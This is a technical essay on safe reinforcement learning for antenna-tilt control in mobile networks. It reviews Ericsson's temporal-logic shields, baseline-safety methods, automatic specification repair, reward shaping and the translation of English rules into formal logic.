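The first printed formula requires all three indicators to be good at every step, which allows only one of the eight possible combinations of good and bad. The English description rules out only the combination in which all three are bad, so it allows the other seven. The meaning of the main result therefore depends on which version the program used. Under the printed formula, at least one indicator was bad in 18.4% of states. Under the English version, all three were bad at once in 18.4% of states, which would mean a much worse network.

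An antenna that overshoots at every step except one satisfies the second formula as printed. The formula also consists only of "eventually" clauses, which no finite run can violate, so it makes no individual state unsafe. If the counts of 994 and 639 do belong to this formula, the program must have used some other test, such as whether the antenna was overshooting.

In the third, the "always" applies to coverage but not to quality, so quality has to be high only once. The English is also ambiguous. The correction in the table requires both indicators to be high again and again, but if "over all futures" means at every step, the formula should be G(covHigh ∧ qualHigh).

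These mistakes may be only in the paper, not in the program. Still, they weaken the claim that temporal logic makes such requirements easy to express, because specialists wrote these formulas and an operator would have to notice the differences.

Even after correction, all three classify indicators as high or low and never compare a value with an earlier one, so none is a monotonicity rule. None includes capacity either. The experiments therefore did not test the blog post's example of a capacity indicator that may only improve.

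The simulator might not have been able to test a rule about capacity either. Aumayr and colleagues, also at Ericsson, used a simulated network with the same numbers of base stations, cells and users, and the same antenna height and tilt range. They left capacity out of their plots because antenna tilt had no effect on it in any of their experiments. If the simulator of Nikou and colleagues behaved the same way, the shield could not have used a rule about capacity to choose between tilts.

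### Doing no worse than a baseline

Other Ericsson researchers had defined safety differently in 2020. They required a learner to perform at least as well as a policy the operator already accepted.

Vannella and colleagues trained a learner entirely on logs of 25 to 500 moves made by such a baseline policy. If the log contains fewer examples of an action in similar states than a set threshold, the learner copies the baseline. Otherwise, it is free to choose what looks best. A high threshold makes the learner cautious, and a threshold of 0 turns it into an ordinary deep Q-learner.

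They used two baselines, an operator's existing rules and a neural network whose training they had stopped early. They then tested the resulting policies on new simulated configurations and averaged the results over 20 runs. Rewards closer to 0 are better:

| Policy | Average reward | Average over the worst 5% of runs | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tilts | −0.562 | −0.649 | −0.681 |
| Partly trained network | −0.327 | −0.448 | −0.527 |
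| Learner based on that network | −0.278 | −0.399 | −0.486 |
| Operator's rules | −0.219 | −0.309 | −0.626 |
| Learner based on those rules | −0.151 | −0.224 | 0.295 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 | −0.295 |

The one positive figure is probably missing a minus sign. Both learners beat their baselines on every measure, and as few as 50 recorded moves were enough for an improvement. But the learner based on the partly trained network still had a lower average reward than the operator's rules, so a guarantee of doing no worse than a baseline doesn't ensure good performance when the baseline is weak.

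The learner based on the operator's rules closed 87.2% of the gap between those rules and the best policy found. Vannella and colleagues attribute this figure to a log of 100 moves and a threshold of 10, but their table labels it with a threshold of 100. The table's label is probably wrong, because with 100 moves and a threshold of 100, the learner would have to copy the baseline almost everywhere. The discrepancy matters because this learner's results varied a lot with the threshold, especially in the worst cell.

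The paper's printed formula for counting similar examples also has a problem. It adds up the distances between the present state and the logged states in which the baseline took the same action, so a state far from everything in the log gets a high count, as if the log covered it well. If the program used this formula, it could let the learner depart from the baseline in states where it should have copied it.

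Aumayr and colleagues let the learner train on the simulated network while a shield compared its proposals with those of one or more baselines. They tested two ways of choosing between them:

- **Prediction:** a neural network predicts the coverage, capacity and quality that would follow each proposed action, and the shield picks the action with the best prediction.
- **Gradual handover:** the shield picks a baseline's action with probability k, which starts close to 1. In the main tests, k fell by 0.1 whenever the average reward over recent episodes was at least as high as over the episodes before them.

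Over six training runs, the unrestricted learner at first performed well below the baseline. A learner with either shield performed about as well as the baseline from the start, and later slightly better in most cases. The prediction network worked about as well when Aumayr and colleagues trained it on data from a real mobile network. Gradual handover gives weaker protection than prediction because it does not check the learner's own actions. Once k has fallen to 0.7, 30% of actions reach the mobile network unchecked.

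Neither method requires capacity to keep improving, since gains in coverage or quality can offset a loss in capacity. Nikou and colleagues object that baseline methods keep the reward above some level but do not block particular kinds of behaviour. That is true of Vannella and colleagues' method. Aumayr and colleagues' shield does replace actions, but based on performance rather than a rule the operator has written. No one has compared the two kinds of safety on the same measures, so the published figures cannot show which works better.

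### What Ericsson did next

Ericsson applied for a patent on the companion MDP. The application, *Methods And Apparatus For Implementing Reinforcement Learning* (Nikou and Mujumdar, 2024), describes a system that pairs this small model with an automaton for the operator's "intent", a statement of what the network should achieve. The system uses the pairs to select among the actions the learner suggests.

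Ericsson's other 2024 work on intents, *Accelerating reinforcement learning for intent-based RAN optimization*, uses a different method. It describes an internal research system in which a program converts an intent into a reward, with a weight for each objective. The learner adjusts the computing resources of network software, not antenna tilt. A separate guardrail blocks actions that look unsafe based on past outcomes or an expert's rules.

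This puts the operator's wishes back into the reward, which the approach in the 2020 post was meant to avoid. It also has the drawback predicted in that post, that each new intent requires a new policy. Ericsson addresses this by training policies for different intents in advance from recorded data. In one test, two learners were trained on the same data for different intents, and each did better on the intent it was trained for. The separate guardrail still preserves one idea from the earlier work, that safety should not depend on the reward alone.

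Ericsson's white paper *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (June 2026) uses antenna tilt as an example but does not mention temporal logic. It focuses on explaining a learner's choices, for instance by answering "When is uptilt performed?" It also recommends guardrails and "directional expectation" tests. These tests resemble the tests for monotone policies and, like them, cannot show that capacity never falls.

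Ericsson also sells a tilt optimiser based on reinforcement learning, which it advertises as improving coverage and capacity "without degrading the quality of the network". This claim resembles a monotonicity rule for quality, but it is not a formal specification.

### Rules in other network studies

Recent studies of mobile networks constrain learners mostly with fixed limits on an indicator. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), engineers commonly train a policy offline or in simulation and then allow only limited, monitored changes on the live network. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) criticises learned tilt control for lacking safety guarantees and instead uses a search method that treats performance and safety as separate functions.

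*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) provides the clearest test of a separate constraint. Its learner divides a simulated cell's radio capacity among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. A second model predicts the delay each division would cause. If the predicted delay exceeds the operator's limit, a safety layer substitutes the closest division that should stay within that limit.

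A similar learner without the safety layer, which had the delay limits only in its reward, broke the long-run limit in all four types of test. The tests varied the traffic and the strictness of the limit. A method with a Lagrange multiplier worked well only when conditions resembled those in training. The safety layer reduced violations at individual steps by up to 93% compared with these two methods, but it used more radio capacity than the learner without it.

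These results support Ericsson's practical complaint about rewards, but Nagib and colleagues tried only one weighting of delay against resource use, so a heavier weight on delay might have done better. Their safety layer also depends on a prediction whose typical error was 4.42 on a scale of delays from 0 to 50, which is large when the strictest limit is 5 milliseconds. Nagib and colleagues suggest this error may explain why the layer did worse when they tightened the limit.

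In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) went beyond simulation and used an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones. They replaced trained neural networks with readable formulas and if-then rules, and added a two-stage shield. The first stage corrects actions that break a fixed rule, such as a resource budget. If the estimated risk is still too high, the second stage repeats an action that worked safely in the most similar past situation.

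The readable policies earned 78% of the original learner's reward when dividing up radio capacity and 87% when deciding which cell should serve a phone. Lu and colleagues also replaced the neural network, so the lost reward does not show the effect of the safety rules alone.

Network research still uses temporal logic, but in a different role. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) uses recorded indicators to find short formulas that predict whether a network meets a broader requirement, such as a good experience for mobile gamers. The method returns several formulas with a statistical guarantee of reliability, and it worked on both simulated and testbed data. An operator could check one of these formulas and give it to a shield, but the study does not enforce the formulas on a learner.

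## When the declared bounds are wrong

A shield that enforces a rule perfectly can still do harm if the rule forbids the only route to a better setting. Suppose two neighbouring antennas can each point up or down, and a controller can change one per step. Their joint capacity is 3 with both up, 2 with one up and one down, and 5 with both down. If the rule only allows capacity to improve, the controller can't get from both up to both down, because the first step would lower capacity from 3 to 2.

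If both antennas start tilted up, tilting either one down lowers capacity from 3 to 2. The monotonicity rule therefore permits only leaving both alone, and capacity stays at 3 forever. With the capacity reached as the reward and γ = 0.9, staying at 3 gives a return of 30, while tilting one antenna down and then the other gives 2 + 45 = 47. If one antenna starts down, the rule permits tilting the other down, and the learner can reach a capacity of 5.

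More training does not help, because the shield blocks the settings that would reveal the loss. The network's logs contain only level 3, so nobody can tell from them that the rule lowers the return. An operator could find out by training a second learner without the rule on a simulator and comparing the two returns.

### Getting past the dip

There are at least three ways to make level 5 reachable:

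- **Short dips:** capacity may fall by one level if it is back at its previous level or higher on the next step.
- **A joint action:** the monotonicity rule stays as it is, but the controller may change both antennas in the same step.
- **A deadline:** capacity must rise above 3 within two steps, whatever it does on the way.

The joint action produces the run 3, 5, which never falls. The other two replace the rule, as would the requirement to stay within one level of the best so far. Each new rule accepts 3, 2, 5, but they differ on other runs:

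| Rule | 3, 2, 5, 5, … | 3, 2, 3, 2, … | 3, 2, 2, 2, … | 3, 0, 5, 5, … | 3, 3, 3, 3, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | broken | broken | broken | broken | satisfied |
| Short dips | satisfied | satisfied | broken | broken | satisfied |
| Within one level of its best | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | broken | satisfied |
| Above 3 within two steps | satisfied | broken | broken | satisfied | broken |

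If the rule allows short dips, subscribers can lose capacity every other step. The run 3, 2, 3, 2 averages 2.5, which is worse than leaving the antennas unchanged, so the operator would also want a minimum gap between dips. A one-level dip for one step would also not be enough if capacity fell to 1 with one antenna down, or if three antennas had to change before capacity rose. The operator would have to know how deep and long the dip must be before knowing whether it leads to higher capacity.

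The joint action keeps the rule intact, but the controller can no longer observe the effect of one change before making the other. If its prediction is wrong, both antennas end up badly set. Real antennas may also respond a moment apart, with an unmeasured dip in between. The number of joint actions also grows quickly with the number of antennas. Three tilt actions per antenna give nine combinations for two antennas, but about 10 billion for the 21 cells in Ericsson's simulation. Nikou and colleagues ran the controller separately for each cell, so coordinated moves would have to be added.

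A deadline limits how long a dip lasts but not how deep it is, so it accepts 3, 0, 5. It also doesn't restrict what happens after capacity has risen. One rule relaxes another, or is weaker than it, if it accepts every run the other accepts and some more. By that definition, "short dips" is weaker than "never falls", and "within one level of its best" is weaker still. The deadline does not relax the monotonicity rule, because it rejects the run 3, 3, 3, 3, which that rule accepts. If 3 were already the best these antennas could do, no policy could meet the deadline.

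### Rules that no policy can meet

A rule can be impossible for two reasons. It may contradict itself, as in "capacity is always at least 3 and is at some point 2", so no run on any network satisfies it. It may also be satisfied by some runs that no controller for this network can guarantee. A program detects a contradiction by searching for any satisfying run. It detects the second problem by working backwards through the model, as it does to build a shield, and finding that it has removed the starting state.

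In the 2021 Ericsson work, a formula with no safe trace would have made the shield block every action. Nikou and colleagues changed such formulas by trial and error until some safe traces existed, and wrote that they were looking for an automatic way to do it.

A rule can also become impossible to satisfy while the system is running. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The shield's designer assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

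A shield on a live network needs a fallback for this case, because even leaving the tilt unchanged is an action. The shield could return to a tilt that engineers have approved, hand the decision to an engineer, or take the action that breaks the rule least. This last approach is called *minimum-violation* planning and goes back at least to a 2013 paper by Tumova and colleagues that *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) cites.

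"Least" needs a definition, though. If one action causes a single fall of three levels and another causes two falls of one level each, the first action is better if we count falls, but the second is better if we count the levels lost.

When rules conflict, the operator can rank them. Suppose evening traffic will lower capacity unless the controller tilts the antenna down, but a downtilt would leave a hole in coverage. If the coverage rule ranks first, the controller leaves the tilt alone and capacity falls; otherwise, it tilts the antenna down. A strict ranking has the same drawback as the two-part reward of Shakerinava and colleagues, because the slightest gain on the first rule outweighs any loss on the second.

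### Repairing rules automatically

Several programs can now do part of what Ericsson did by trial and error. Two of them use GR(1), a restricted form of LTL in which a rule consists of assumptions about the environment and the guarantees the controller must keep as long as those assumptions hold. With this restriction, the time needed to build a controller grows polynomially with the size of the problem, rather than doubly exponentially as it does for LTL in general.

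RepairRL, the system of Georgescu and colleagues from 2025, pauses the learner when a monitor detects that an assumption has failed. It then works through four steps:

1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. It checks whether a controller can still keep all the guarantees.
3. If not, it computes a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation, and uses this to weaken the guarantees.
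4. It builds a new shield from the repaired rule.

In the mine, the first step allows high water and methane to occur together. The second step then fails because the pump cannot be both on and off, so the program has to weaken one of the two requirements. Weakening one risks a flood, and weakening the other risks an explosion. The formula does not rank an explosion as worse than a flood, so someone has to state that preference.

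The researchers tested RepairRL on the mine and on the Atari game Seaquest. Learners with the adaptive shield earned close to the best possible reward and complied fully with the logical rules. However, once the program weakens a guarantee, its proof covers only the weaker version, so an operator who is told that a learner complied fully also needs to know which version of the rule it followed.

A repair can also weaken the specification more than necessary. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of a controller that shares a communication channel between two devices. It must eventually grant every request, never serve both devices at once, and serve neither while the channel is locked. Its designer wrongly assumed that the channel is never locked. An earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the guarantee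 about locked channels, so the new controller could ignore the lock. A better repair keeps every guarantee and assumes only that the channel always becomes available again eventually.

Their own method searches for several repairs and ranks them by criteria that include closeness to the original and robustness to further surprises. In five case studies, it found repairs that kept all the original guarantees. Ranking is harder when repairs change both assumptions and guarantees, because weakening an assumption makes the controller's task more demanding, while weakening a guarantee makes it easier.

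Designers can also make an impossible rule achievable by assuming more about the environment. *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (2025) points out that a stronger assumption has the same effect as a weaker goal, and may suit changes in the environment better. An operator could do this for the capacity rule by assuming that traffic never grows, but the proof, though correct, would be of no use on any evening when traffic grows. Georgescu and colleagues (2026) warn designers against choosing assumptions to make a rule achievable rather than to describe the real environment.

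*Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) finds the smallest extension to a deadline that lets the system meet it. In the paper's example, a lift must arrive within 30 seconds of a call, but its motor has failed and the slower backup needs 60. A program checks the rule against a model of the system. If it finds a run that breaks the rule, it extends the deadline just enough to admit that run and checks again. It stops when the rule holds for every run of the model, or when it has proved that no extension would be enough.

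For a controller that tilts both antennas down in turn, the program could start with the rule "whenever capacity falls below 3, it returns to at least 3 within 0 steps". The run 3, 2, 5 breaks this rule, so the program extends the limit to one step, and the rule then holds. If the controller stopped after the first tilt, capacity would stay at 2 and no time limit would make the rule hold. The method changes only time limits, so it cannot be used to set how deep a dip may be. It also assesses an existing system instead of searching for a better policy.

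Reinforcement learning can also use flexible deadlines. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) allows rules with extended time windows and encodes the extra time in the automaton that tracks the task.

None of these repair methods would react to the two antennas stuck at 3. The methods start work when an assumption fails, when no controller can satisfy the rule, or when a system violates it. The stuck antennas satisfy the monotonicity rule, so the methods would not detect that the rule reduces performance.

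### Errors in the model behind the rule

Even a well-chosen rule protects the network only as well as the model predicts violations. Ericsson's companion MDP sorts each indicator into bins, which can hide a steady decline. Suppose each bin covers 10 megabits per second and a certain tilt action lowers throughput by 0.5 every time. If the logged values are spread evenly across the bins, only one logged use of the action in 20 crosses a boundary, so the model gives the action a 5% risk of moving throughput to a lower bin. A shield that blocks actions with a risk of 10% or more always permits it, even though 20 such actions lower throughput by a full bin. The model assigns the same 5% risk at each step because it does not record how close throughput is to the edge of its bin.

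Leaving out an indicator can hide a risk, as omitting the tilt did in the earlier example, but it can also exaggerate one. If 90% of the logged cases in that example had a steep beam instead of a shallow one, the model would estimate the risk at 27.2%, and the shield would block the action even at a shallow tilt, where the real risk is 2%.

Labels can also be too coarse. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a maze of nine rooms in which the learner has to reach a middle region and then a goal. Part of the middle region is a trap, so the learner can reach the region at a point from which it can never reach the goal. The paper's program, AutoSpec, samples runs, finds the places from which the learner fails, and removes them from the region. If that is not enough, it can add intermediate targets or alternative routes.

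Every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined rule also satisfies the original. AutoSpec is therefore safe to use on a rule that is too vague, but it cannot loosen one that is too strict.

When a shield estimates risk from few examples, it can permit risky actions and block safer ones. Suppose the log contains ten examples of an action in a given state, and the shield blocks the action if at least one of them led to a fall. If the action's true risk is 15%, there is a 20% chance that none of the ten led to a fall and the shield permits it. If the true risk is only 2%, there is still an 18% chance that at least one did and the shield blocks it.

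Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 10% requires 29 examples without a fall. Three indicators with ten bins each give 1,000 states, so collecting 29 examples of each of three possible actions in every state requires 87,000 logged moves, even if they are evenly spread. Narrower bins would reduce the first kind of error but make this one worse. Doubling the number of bins per indicator multiplies the number of states by eight and increases the required log to about 700,000 moves.

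Nikou and colleagues did not measure how much such errors contribute to violations. Nagib and colleagues suspected prediction error when their network-slicing safety layer did worse under a strict limit, but they did not vary the error alone.

### Using the rule as advice

A designer who doubts a rule can use it to guide the learner without forbidding anything. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) turns a temporal formula into potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A program uses the formula and a graph of possible moves to find the actions that carry no risk of ever breaking the formula, and gives them a higher potential than all others. Earlier proofs covered discounted rewards, and Jiang and colleagues proved that the learner can also recover the best policy when it maximises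 the long-run average reward.

Suppose the advice for the two antennas is that capacity should never fall. Any change that lowers capacity has a potential of −1, and everything else has a potential of 0. The learner ranks its actions by its own estimate plus the potential. All estimates start at 0, so at first the learner prefers to leave both antennas up.

With enough exploration, these sums approach the true values, measured against the best long-run average of 5. Tilting the first antenna down means one step at level 2, a loss of 3. Waiting means one step at level 3, a loss of 2, and the loss of 3 from tilting still follows. Tilting therefore has a value of −3 and waiting −5, so the learner tilts the antenna despite the temporary drop. A potential of −100 would lead to the same final ranking, but the learner might take far longer to try tilting.

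Jiang and colleagues compared shaping with a shield built from the same formula and with a learner that had neither. They used three kinds of simulated task and tested each with an accurate formula and a flawed one. In the cleaning and grid tasks, they averaged the rewards over 100 runs:

| Task and rule | Accurate rule | Flawed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot stays in the kitchen | Shield leads from the start; shaping soon catches up | Some dirt is in the corridor: shield misses it, shaping finds it |
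| Cleaning robot keeps a person in view | Shield does best | Some dirt is in the corridor: shaping does best |
| Cart balancing a pole stays in the scoring range | Shield and shaping both do much better than neither | Stated range is −2 to 2, real one −2.4 to 2.4: shaping beats shield |
| Agent in a 6 × 6 grid moves only down or right | Shield does best | A wall blocks the way: shield never reaches the best average |

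In the flawed cart rule, the designer declared a scoring range 17% narrower than the real one, which was enough to make the shield perform worse than the alternative. In the grid, an agent directly above the wall could not get round it by moving only down or right, so it was stuck until the simulation moved it to a random square after 100 steps without success.

In another version of the cleaning task, the robot had two pieces of advice, to keep the person in view and to stay in the corridor. When the person left the corridor, the shield permitted no actions. Shaping added the two potentials, and the robot learned to follow the person along the corridor and keep sweeping there when the person went into another room.

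In theory, wrong advice can slow learning because the learner has to overcome it. In these tests, however, the shaped learner did better than the unaided one even with a flawed rule. The flawed rules were still largely good advice, and Jiang and colleagues left deliberately misleading rules to later work. Shaping also worked with a rough model, in which the researchers predicted the cart's next position from its current speed alone, ignoring the force the learner was about to apply.

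The comparison favours shaping partly because breaking these rules did no damage. Jiang and colleagues describe the discouraged actions as not recommended rather than unsafe, and they measured only reward, not violations. If leaving the kitchen had injured someone, the shield would have been worth using despite its lower reward.

A shield is the right choice when one violation would do more harm than permanently missing a better setting, and when the operator has good reason to trust both the rule and the model. Shaping is better when the rule is a rule of thumb and violations during training are acceptable, as in a simulator. An operator can also use both. For example, a shield could keep the two antennas' joint capacity at 2 or above, while shaping discourages every drop in it. The learner would then start cautiously but could still discover level 5.

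### Learning rules from network data

If an operator knows which outcomes it wants but not what the indicators must do to produce them, it can learn a rule from data. The method in *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning*, first published in February 2026, starts with recorded traces that users or an application have marked as good or bad.

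A learning program proposes up to ten STL formulas for the same data, and the method keeps those that are short enough and different enough from one another. It calibrates both thresholds on other data sets, which guarantees with 95% confidence that the chance that no kept formula reaches 80% accuracy stays below a chosen limit, such as 20%. The method then picks the formula with the highest worst-case agreement with the others.

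The traces recorded a phone's throughput and delay on an indoor 5G network for 50 seconds, and a speed-test application rated the connection for video streaming. The chosen formulas classified about 87% of traces correctly, compared with 66% for a standard method that learns one formula.

The guarantee concerns accuracy on traces like the recorded ones, and a formula can be accurate on those without being the right rule. In a simulated gaming test, the researchers knew the true rule, because they had used it to mark the traces:

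- **True rule:** latency stays below 100 milliseconds throughout, and the backlog of waiting data stays below 30 kilobytes for the last five steps.
- **Learned rule:** latency stays below 137 milliseconds from step 20 to step 31, and the backlog stays below 55 kilobytes from step 25 to step 60.

The learned rule classified 96.9% of the traces correctly. But a connection with a constant latency of 130 milliseconds and no backlog satisfies the learned rule while breaking the true rule at every step. Such traces must have been rare in the data, though they might become more common once a reinforcement learner trains within the learned bounds, because it would learn to produce them whenever they brought more reward. An operator should therefore test a learned rule on traces from a learner trained under it, as well as on old recordings.

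The method could not have found the capacity rule either, unless someone had first added the change in capacity to the recorded indicators.

### Translating rules from English

Most operators will state a rule in words, and someone has to translate it into a formula. Specialists make mistakes when they do this (none of Ericsson's printed formulas matched its English version), and so do language models. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues trained a small language model to translate English into STL, with separate rewards for using the right facts, preserving the meaning, keeping the formula short and resembling a reference formula. On two sets of test sentences, 68% and 60% of its symbols matched the reference. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 scored 47% and 23%.

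This measure does not give the share of correct translations. A formula with one wrong operator can match the reference in almost every symbol, and a correct formula can score badly because it is written differently, as with "always not p" and "not eventually p". The models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The kinds of error are more informative. In 100 formulas from the new model, Fang and colleagues counted 15 wrong operators, 18 wrong numbers, 6 errors in the basic facts and 14 cases of redundancy.

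In one case, an earlier model translated "remains less than 0.3" as "is eventually less than 0.3". The same error in a rule that capacity must remain at 3 or above would turn a safety property into a requirement that capacity reach 3 at least once, and a shield would then permit almost any fall. In another case, the model left out one of two conditions, so a car's rear brake would respond to an obstacle even when the car was not in reverse. Both formulas are grammatically correct, so a syntax checker would accept them.

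Operators can judge example traces more easily than formulas. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses language models to translate a requirement into LTL for finite traces, converts the alternative translations into automata, and computes the sets of traces on which they disagree. For "capacity should only improve", one translation might forbid every fall while another might allow short dips, so only the second would accept the trace 3, 2, 5. An operator who can't read either formula can still say whether the one-step dip to 2 is acceptable.
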